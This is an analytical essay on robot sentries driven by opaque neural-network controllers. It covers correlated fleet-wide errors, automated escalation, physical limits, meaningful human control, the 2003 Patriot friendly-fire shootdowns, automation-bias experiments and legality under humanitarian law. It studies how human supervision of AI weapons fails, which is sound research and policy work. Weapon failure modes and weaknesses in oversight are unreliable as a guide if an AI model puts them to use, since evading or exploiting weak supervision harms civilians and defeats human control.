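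In one of the harder tests, the arm had to move around a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of the trials. Giving it ten times as many demonstrations had reduced its collision rate only from 12.7% to 10.0%. A conventional planning program succeeded in 87% of trials with no collisions. The planner had an advantage because it received the exact position of everything in the scene, whereas π0.5 had to work from camera images. Still, the planner's results show that the movement itself was possible and that the difficulty lay in perceiving the scene and choosing a path.

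In another test, when the researchers rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate fell only slightly, from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed the increase in collisions.

Most of the failures involved no collision. The arm stalled until time ran out, twisted into a position from which it could not continue, or smoothly picked up the wrong object because it looked like the right one. Picking up the wrong object does little harm in a kitchen, but an armed robot that made the equivalent mistake would aim steadily and accurately at the wrong person.

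These experiments make it hard to believe that a controller will be safe around people just because it moves well or refuses cruel orders. They cannot provide an error rate for the sentry.

### One flaw in five hundred robots

Scharre's main argument is that when an army has many robots with the same software, they may well all make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. A soldier's mistake can also kill a lot of people, but soldiers differ, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one together.

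Suppose an army has 500 sentries, and each makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, the average number of robots that err on a given day is

$$500 \times 0.01 = 5.$$

The number of errors in a day will nearly always be between 0 and 12. Now suppose the errors all come from one condition that affects every robot on the same 1% of days, such as a frost that changes how warm bodies look to a thermal camera. The average is still five errors a day, or about 1,825 a year, but on 99 days out of 100 there are none, and on the remaining day all 500 robots err at once.

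Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. If $n$ is the number of robots, $p$ the chance that each errs, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two robots, the standard deviation of the daily total, roughly its typical distance from the average, is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}.$$

For this fleet, $\sigma$ is about 2 if the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$) and about 50 if they all coincide ($\rho = 1$). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 16, so even a small shared weakness makes days with many errors much more likely.

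An army can prepare for five errors a day by keeping medics and investigators ready, and it can withdraw the robots if the number rises. But five hundred errors in one morning might be a massacre, or an attack on the army's own troops along a whole front.

A shared flaw is also hard to find in advance. Suppose the army tries out all 500 robots for 60 days. With independent errors it would see about 300 of them. With the shared flaw, the chance that the condition never occurs in that time is

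$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

The army would then have 30,000 robot-days without an error. If it wrongly treated them as independent tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.01% on the error rate, when the true rate is 1%. The trial has in effect tested the shared condition only 60 times, so the correct upper bound is 5%.

Hand-written software can also give every machine the same flaw. According to Scharre, when eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre also cites estimates that very careful testing can reduce mistakes in hand-written code to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. A program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would still have 2,000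 to 10,000 mistakes.

Opacity makes this problem worse. After the F-22 failure, engineers could search for the instructions that handled longitude and time. If the sentries failed in the frost, the engineers might not realise that frost was the cause, because the robots would also have shared that day's light, clothing and foot traffic. They could retrain the network on footage from that day, but they would not know whether they had removed the flaw or only taught the network to handle that footage. Retraining might also create another flaw, which an update would copy to the whole fleet.

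One advantage of copies is that a repair that works reaches all 500 robots overnight, whereas an army has to retrain soldiers one by one. Soldiers can also share errors, for instance when a false intelligence report sends a whole brigade to the wrong village. An army could make its robots less likely to share errors by running several different networks, although networks trained on the same footage may have many of the same weaknesses.

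An enemy who can create the condition that makes all 500 robots fail, for instance with a pattern printed on a sheet, can choose when they fail.

### When two sides' machines meet

A flaw in one army's robots can also set off the other army's robots. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the official report, a trading program sold as many shares in 20 minutes as would normally take several hours to sell. Other firms' high-speed programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. Researchers dispute how much each cause contributed, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. But it is fairly clear that fast automated trading made the fall worse.

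Something similar could happen at a border. One side's robot sentry mistakes a warning shot for an attack and returns fire. The other side's machines detect real gunfire and shoot back, which their own rules count as self-defence, and the first side's machines now have a real attack to respond to. If each response takes half a second and a supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the machines have responded to each other twenty times before a person decides anything. Neither side could have tested this beforehand, because neither has access to the other's software. After the flash crash, American regulators relied on circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when a price falls too quickly, but no regulator could impose a pause in a war.

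The escalation might even begin with a machine that works as designed. Scharre imagines an autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis, before any fighting. If it attacks an enemy radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime, it has in effect started the war.

People can slow such a sequence down. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, a consideration that was not part of the warning system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war.

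Opacity could also make a crisis harder to end. A government whose robot has fired across a border will want to tell its neighbour that this was an accident. If its engineers can't say why the robot fired, the neighbour has little reason to believe the claim. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes more generally how weak software can lead to malfunction, and malfunction to miscalculation and escalation between states.

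Fast escalation is a more serious worry with missiles, aircraft and ships than with slow ground robots that carry a few hundred rounds each. A firefight between robot sentries could kill everyone at a border post, but governments would still have to decide whether to go to war over it. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that armies also have an incentive to keep people involved, because machines could kill their own side's troops faster than anyone can intervene.

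### Can a robot simply hold fire?

A natural objection is that a robot can hold fire longer than a soldier can. Arkin argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait until it has reliably identified its target. On this view, a robot's body would be an advantage, because an army can replace it.

This is partly right. The *EmbodiSafety* results suggest that engineers can train a model to hold back, since the best models did so too often. An army that valued farmers' lives more than the ammunition in its depot could accept such a robot. But holding fire when uncertain helps only if the robot's uncertainty signals appear in the right cases, and the networks that mistook static for animals showed almost no measurable uncertainty. The sentry's job is also to protect the depot and the soldiers in it, so waiting can endanger them even if the robot itself is expendable.

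The case for letting a robot decide alone is also weaker when the robot can wait before firing. Scharre points out that a missile may leave no time for human approval, but that attackers on foot move slowly enough for approval to put the defender at little disadvantage. If a sentry robot can wait ten seconds to be sure, a human can usually review the decision in that time.

Deciding when to hold fire may also require more than correct identification. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports Scharre's story, from service as a soldier, about a little girl scouting for enemy fighters. Scharre's team did not consider shooting her, but Scharre believes that a robot programmed to follow the laws of war would have. This is a good argument against giving a robot only legal rules, but a weak one against learned controllers in particular, because a robot with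 readable, hand-written rules could still shoot the girl, while a network that had learned from soldiers' restraint might spare her.

### Simple weapons are irreversible too

Another objection is that every weapon can cause irreversible harm, whatever software controls it. Nobody can call back a bullet or an artillery shell, and people have accepted both for centuries.

The objection is correct, but an autonomous weapon can do more irreversible things after the last human decision. Scharre shows this by comparing four weapons that could all use the same sensor and program to find enemy radars. One is the HARM, an American missile that a crew fires at a particular radar, and two are hypothetical drones.

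| Weapon | How long it can search | What it can hit if its program fails |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes of flight | One wrong object, close to the intended target |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong object, anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that needs approval for each strike | Many hours | Usually one wrong object before a person can stop further strikes |
| Drone that strikes on its own | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One wrong object for each missile it carries |

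The program is equally good or bad in every row, but the rows differ in how far a single mistake can spread. A shell is like the HARM in this respect, since someone chose where it would land. The third premise is therefore weak if it means only that weapons kill irreversibly, but much stronger if it means that one bad decision procedure can kill repeatedly over a wide area before a person makes another decision.

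### Limits that work without understanding

The comparison also suggests limiting how much a weapon can do, however its controller behaves. If the sentry carries 20 rounds, it can fire at most 20 shots before a soldier reloads it. Metal stops on the mount can keep the barrel pointed at the fence and away from the road. An earth bank behind the fence can catch bullets that would otherwise travel for kilometres, and a mechanical timer can cut power to the trigger at dawn. An officer or an inspector from another country can check all of these without knowing anything about neural networks.

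Such limits work best when they are outside the software. A program that keeps the robot inside certain coordinates depends on satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can fake. If the limit is just another input to the learned controller, nobody can be sure that the robot will stay within it. Physical access also helps because it doesn't depend on the software. Scharre notes that crews usually work alongside the automatic guns now in service, are connected to them by wire, and can disable a gun by hand. A crew can't do this when the robot is several kilometres away.

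The limits must also apply to the whole fleet. Five hundred sentries with 20 rounds each have 10,000 rounds between them, and a shared flaw could make the sentries fire them all on the same morning. An army could reduce this risk by switching on only 50 robots at a time, or by giving new software to a few robots several months before the rest. A slow rollout is especially useful for a controller that nobody can read, because it exposes only a few robots to rare conditions at first. But it won't reveal a weakness that an enemy has found and is saving for later.

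These measures make the robot less effective in combat. A robot with 20 rounds may run out during a real attack, and one that can fire only towards the fence is useless against raiders who come by the road. Commanders will be tempted to relax the limits after a few quiet months, although, given the fleet's figures, a few quiet months are very little evidence that the robots are safe.

Physical limits restrict how many people a robot can kill and where, but not which people it kills within the permitted area. This hardly matters if the area contains only enemy vehicles, or only open sea and incoming missiles, and a commander can then accept knowing much less about the controller. At the depot, the bank and the small magazine would protect the village beyond the fence, but not the farmer who has come through the gap after a goat.

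## Meaningful human control when the machine is opaque

The fourth premise is that a human supervisor cannot supply the missing understanding. If this premise is false, an army could let an opaque controller drive the sentry and aim its gun, and rely on a person to stop it from shooting the farmer. Most governments that discuss autonomous weapons promise to keep people in control of them. But a person can sit at the sentry's screen without influencing whom it shoots, so campaigners, and later philosophers, have asked for "meaningful" control.

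### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 during a dispute with the British government. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal. Both statements can be true if "control" means little more than programming the aircraft and launching it.

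Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set out requirements for every individual attack. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why any specific object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

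The demand for information is hard to meet with a learned controller. On a strict reading, an operator lacks control if they cannot find out why the robot selected a particular person, however well the robot performs. In a later paper for UN talks, Article 36 (2016) asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and explained that "transparent" means "practical users can understand how it works". That could be a lower standard, since a user can understand how a weapon works in general without knowing the reason for each choice.

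*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) begins with weapons that militaries already use without much controversy. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets while a person supervises. Some academics had proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody who used a catapult could do either.

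"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems" (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon so that trained people can control it. The paper describes a case that clearly falls short, in which a person in a room fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, without any idea of what the weapon will hit. A pilot could meet the standard without knowing why the software labelled a blip as hostile, as long as the pilot knew how far to trust the label.

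### Tracking and tracing

These lists give the elements of control without explaining why they amount to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain this with a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a stranger needs help outside fails the first test, because he recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons behind the action are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

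The tracking condition requires the system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices separate the person from the effect. To do this it must also respond to the relevant facts. The test for facts comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let $P$ be the fact that the man at the fence has a rifle, and $C$ the sentry's classification of him as armed. The sentry tracks $P$ if

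$$P \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg P \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg C,$$

where the arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". The robot must classify the man as armed if he has a rifle, and must not do so if he hasn't.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct answers does not prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves, the same kind of mistake as recognising tanks by the weather. Responding to reasons also requires the robot to change its behaviour when the officer at the depot has a new reason for restraint, such as a ceasefire.

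Under the tracing condition, at least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the sentry's programmers know that it confuses hoes with rifles but regard its use as the army's business, while the officer accepts responsibility for the robot but overestimates its abilities. Nobody intends any harm, and between them they know everything they need to, but no one person meets the condition. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

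An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. On this theory, the commander has meaningful control, because the weapon's behavior follows the commander's own bad reasons, and the commander is plainly guilty of an unlawful attack.

### Whether an opaque controller can meet the conditions

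Neither condition excludes neural networks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system based on probabilities can track the facts if it responds to them reliably enough for its purpose. The sentry's network might respond to rifles, but this is difficult to demonstrate and verify. Engineers can edit the rifle or the hoe out of a thermal image, which tests almost exactly what Nozick's formula requires, but the formula has to hold in a far greater variety of circumstances than they can try.

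Getting the robot to track an officer's reasons looks even harder, because the simulated robot arms often ignored changes to their instructions. An army can partly avoid the problem by changing the site. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Moving the farmers' path away from the depot would similarly reduce the number of reasons the robot must respond to.

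Tracing requires someone to have the functional knowledge discussed earlier, an understanding of the weapon's capabilities and effects, but not to know the meaning of every weight. An opaque controller can therefore meet this requirement if testers have learned enough about its behaviour. If nobody knows how it behaves in fog, the requirement is not met there, even if an officer has been named as responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by the lawyer Dan Saxon of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off in time, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. With a learned controller, the general may be unable to answer several of these questions.

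An officer who deploys a machine that nobody understands still seems blameworthy for the harm it does, just as drunk drivers are to blame for accidents because they chose to drink. But a drunk driver does not have much control over the car, so being to blame does not show that the officer controls the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing is meant to do more than identify a culprit. It requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand.

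### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

A person can control the sentry by approving each shot, by watching and vetoing shots, or by setting limits beforehand and leaving it alone.

| Form of control | What happens at the fence | What the person has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot | The robot aims, but fires only if the supervisor agrees | What the man at the fence is doing, from evidence other than the robot's verdict |
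| Supervising with a veto | The robot fires unless the supervisor stops it | The same, and also which situations the robot tends to misjudge |
| Setting limits beforehand | The robot fires within the place, hours and targets that an officer has chosen | How the robot will treat anyone likely to come to the fence in those conditions |

Of the forms of human control, approving each shot requires the least knowledge of how the robot works. A supervisor who can see a man hoeing the ground can refuse the shot without knowing why the robot flagged him. But if the screen shows only a blurred figure in a red frame, the supervisor is not much better off than a person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on.

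Approval also helps only if the supervisor actually checks. In the earlier example of 10,000 people at the fence, the sentry flagged 99 armed people and 198 unarmed ones. Suppose that a supervisor who examines a flag properly recognises 90% of the unarmed people, but examines only a share $c$ of the flags and approves all the others. The number of unarmed people shot is then

$$198\,(1-0.9c).$$

If the supervisor examines every flag, the robot shoots about 20 unarmed people. It shoots 109 if the supervisor examines half of the flags and all 198 if the supervisor examines none, even though a human has approved every shot.

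The supervisor can't study every figure on the screen with equal care, so they need to know when the robot is likely to be wrong. Under a veto system, the robot fires unless the supervisor stops it. If it announced each shot and waited ten seconds, a veto would be nearly as good as requiring approval, as long as the radio link worked. If the link failed, a robot that needs approval would hold fire, while one that only allows a veto would shoot.

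Setting limits beforehand requires the most knowledge, because nobody will be there to step in if something unexpected happens. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less under control. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test of meaningful human control with three factors: time, geography and discernment. A timer and a fence at the depot would address time and geography but would not improve the controller's discernment.

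### Control in planning and command

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how armed forces choose targets, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the person at the trigger. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof argued that armed forces exercise control through a long process in which commanders set aims, analysts propose targets, lawyers and weapons specialists assess them, and planners prepare the mission. Horowitz and Scharre give an example that fits this view. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may be carrying out a decision made by commanders, staff and lawyers, and may rely on sensors and computers to find the target. The pilot's understanding is limited, but humans control the operation as a whole.

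This describes a planned attack on a bridge well, because people chose the bridge. At the depot, the planning ends before the target has appeared. The officer can authorize the robot to shoot armed intruders, but the controller decides whether the man with the hoe is one. The planners therefore control the choice of target only as far as they can foresee what the controller will do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply similarly to Roorda's proposal that NATO's existing targeting procedures are sufficient even if nobody takes part at the moment of attack. They agree that a person can control a weapon from far away and long before an attack, but argue that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without giving them the means to do so. Article 36 adds that the law requires people to judge each attack. It warns that if an army treats a month of shooting along a whole front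 as a single attack, one general judgement replaces hundreds of specific ones.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best evidence about supervisors comes from the Patriot, an American air defence system that follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes the history of the automatic mode. Engineers took it from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft that it could mistake for missiles, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army trusted the mode much more and also reduced the crews'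 training and experience. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but couldn't persuade the army's developers to be more cautious.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic signal to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

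The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory factors. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado satisfied them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, not to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

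Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died. The standby order was supposed to give people more control, but the officer either did not know or had forgotten what would happen when the launchers came off standby.

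*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that a military investigation attributed White's death to operators at two Patriot batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men responsible". An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the army had trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents.

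The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very low error rate was likely to result in a death. The board also counted a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

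Since the Patriot's software was not a learned network, these deaths can't show that neural networks are especially dangerous. Readable code helped the investigators, who could look up the criteria that the Tornado had satisfied. But the crew had only one minute, too little time to study those criteria, so readable code was about as useful to them as unreadable code. Information about the sky might have helped them more than information about the software. A data link, for example, could have shown them that the object the computer had classified as a missile was a friendly aircraft.

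### How well people supervise machines

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works. The general who asked for a study of the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The general also worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The army later trained crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley still thinks automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, because people could not keep up if they insisted on approving every launch.

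Even when people know that something is wrong, they may not intervene quickly. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 near Yemen. During the incident a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us". Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A sentry robot that fired by mistake could empty its magazine in a small fraction of that time.

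Friendly fire also happens when there is no evidence that software misled anyone. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft hit an American F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026, and that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. The investigation into the F-16 incident has not finished. A list of accidents with automated weapons therefore can't establish that automation made them more likely. Experiments are better for that, because researchers can compare people who receive a machine's advice with people who don't.

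Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran such an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some received advice from an AI system, some from a human analyst and some received none, and they could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so soldiers may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a short course on AI could make the sentry's supervisor more likely to trust it too much.

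Expertise in the job does not remove automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that a system's interface can contribute to it even in users as highly trained as pilots.

### Do explanations help a supervisor?

If the sentry's screen displayed a reason for each proposed shot, the supervisor might catch more mistakes, but the reason might also make a wrong flag more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found evidence of the second effect in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and they did no better with explanations than when they saw only the system's confidence in its answer.

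Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got a more encouraging result with mazes in 2023. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People apparently skip checks that take too much effort. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found in 2021 that people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they had to think first, for instance by making their own decision before seeing the AI's. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which could be a problem for operators working a night shift.

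Research on chatbots supports the same conclusion. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or contradicted itself in its explanation, because both gave them something to check.

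None of these participants had to decide within seconds whether to kill someone, and most of the explanations were text. But the results are fairly consistent, and they suggest what the sentry should display. The supervisor has to take a label such as "threat level 93%" on trust, but a frame around the man's hands with the words "long object, possibly a tool" shows the supervisor where to look. The frame is useful even if it does not describe the network's real reasoning, provided that the supervisor treats it as a hint about the scene, not as an explanation of the robot's decision.

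A person's involvement can also make decisions worse. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Some lawyers argue on similar grounds that insisting on more human control could increase civilian deaths. That is possible for a narrow task such as recognising missiles, but less likely at the fence, where a person probably recognises surrender better than any current controller if the picture is clear and there is time to look at it.

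### Is the idea too vague to use?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, meaningful human control might be no more than "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". An engineer cannot build a trigger lock from a specification that says only that control must be "meaningful". Even the theory of tracking and tracing contains an ambiguity, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) sets out to resolve so that designers can apply the theory more easily. Governments that disagree about which weapons to allow can all support the phrase "meaningful human control" because each can give it a different meaning.

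Article 36 replied in 2016 that critics of the word "meaningful" were missing the point. The group said it had chosen the word as a placeholder, to start a discussion about what kind of control is necessary, and that words such as "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague. The official alternatives are no more precise, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the Geneva talks. The reply was fair when the discussion was new, but after more than a decade a placeholder is not enough. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) try to specify what the requirement involves, including for operators' training and the design of the weapon.

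Much of the concept can in fact be measured. To test whether the officer at the depot has a functional understanding of the sentry, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) calls a key component of meaningful human control, examiners could show the officer 100 new scenes, ask what the robot will do in each, and compare the answers with what it does. To test the supervisor, they could secretly mix wrong flags into a simulated shift and calculate

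$$d = \Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{correct flag}) - \Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong flag}).$$

Someone who approves every flag, like the person with the light bulb, scores $1-1=0$. A supervisor who approves 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones scores $0.95-0.10=0.85$. The examiners could repeat the test at four in the morning and after three quiet months. Hawley's findings suggest the score would fall under those conditions. The examiners could also time how long the supervisor takes to stop the robot, and count how many shots it could fire in that time.

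Choosing the minimum score at which an army may use the robot is a moral and political decision, like setting the permitted level of a poison in drinking water. These measurements don't settle it, but a government that accepts a score of 0.4 would at least have to defend that figure, which is harder than declaring that a human is in the loop.

### Control without the machine's reasons

People who cannot check a machine's reasons can still control it if they can check its target. This is the strongest argument for having a person approve each shot. The supervisor needs a clear picture, enough time, and permission to refuse without having to justify the delay. With these, the network only alerts the supervisor to a possible target, and the supervisor decides whether to fire. The fourth premise is then false, because the supervisor does not need to understand the network's reasons.

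People can also control an opaque weapon by setting limits on it, if they know enough about its behaviour to accept whatever it may do within those limits. The navy's missile classifier on the open sea meets this standard. A robot sentry might meet it in a sealed minefield with no civilians for miles, although a surrendering soldier could still come to the fence.

The premise holds when the supervisor has only a veto and a few seconds to use it. The supervisor cannot inspect the controller's reasoning, does not know which flags to doubt, and has spent most of the shift watching the robot be right. The premise also holds when the robot needs the supervisor's approval but the picture is too poor to judge, because the supervisor can then rely only on the robot's verdict. At the depot on a foggy night, the robot would have to wait until the supervisor could see what the man was carrying, or until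 a soldier had walked down to the fence to check.

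## Law and responsibility when a strike cannot be explained

Kwik and van Engers found nothing in the law of armed conflict that expressly forbids weapons with opaque software. The fifth premise in the case against the sentry, that people who use force must foresee its effects and answer for them, therefore depends on rules that governments wrote with shells and bombs in mind. Those rules clearly require foresight, but lawyers disagree about whether they also require an explanation. Philosophers also disagree about who should answer for a death that nobody foresaw.

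### Is an unexplained attack indiscriminate?

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and unlawful everywhere, if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. A weapon that passes this test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack, for instance if an air force drops precision bombs on a whole neighbourhood because one flat contains weapons.

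In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The UN tribunal in The Hague later held that the Orkan was an indiscriminate weapon in that attack, because it scattered too widely for anyone to aim it at particular targets in the city. Engineers understood how the rocket worked, but the judges only needed to know where it was likely to land.

An artillery officer can look up how widely a shell scatters at a given range. The officer at the depot needs to be able to look up which people the robot sentry is likely to shoot by mistake, how often, and in what conditions.

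The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper completed in December 2025, compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing", and concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps learning after an attack has begun, and about swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a set of probabilities.

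The point about probabilities is weak on its own, because gunners also know the effects of their shells only as probabilities and are still allowed to fire. But gunners have figures that are still accurate on the day of the attack, which the users of an opaque network may lack.

The committee's wording also leaves it unclear whether a weapon must pass all three tests. On one reading of its proposed treaty, failing any one of them would make a weapon illegal. The navy's missile classifier on the open sea would then be illegal, although it has never made a mistake.

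The ICRC says the user should understand what the weapon's sensors measure, what it treats as a target, how it might fail, and how weather or enemy tricks could affect it. The paper compares this to knowing whether a bomb follows a laser or a satellite signal, since smoke can block the laser and false signals can mislead satellite guidance. An officer could learn most of this without knowing what any weight in a network means, but nobody may be able to state what a learned controller treats as a target.

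The ICRC says a treaty against opaque weapons is needed, even if they are already illegal, because governments disagree about what existing law implies. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes draft requirements of predictability and explainability as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, but presents the committee's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people as an addition to existing law.

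In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu looks only at effects. Nasu's test is whether a weapon can tell lawful targets from protected people and whether its commander used it lawfully in the circumstances. A commander may let it operate unsupervised after confining it to an area where nobody expects civilians and taking all feasible steps to keep them out. Nasu also asks why a drone that picks out fighters should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits targets in bulk and causes more incidental harm.

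The wording of Additional Protocol I partly supports each side. It refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" and to the advantage "anticipated". These words concern effects, as Nasu says, but people can't expect an effect without some basis for doing so. A strike is therefore illegal if the commander had no good reason beforehand to expect a lawful result, but the lack of an explanation doesn't by itself make it illegal. Either test results from closely matching conditions or knowledge of what the network responds to can provide such a reason.

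Kwik and van Engers reach a similar position. They think an army probably can't lawfully use a fully opaque weapon, but they note that the law has never required perfect accuracy and that one malfunction does not make a weapon illegal. They also cite a stricter standard, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. The sentry would almost certainly fail that test.

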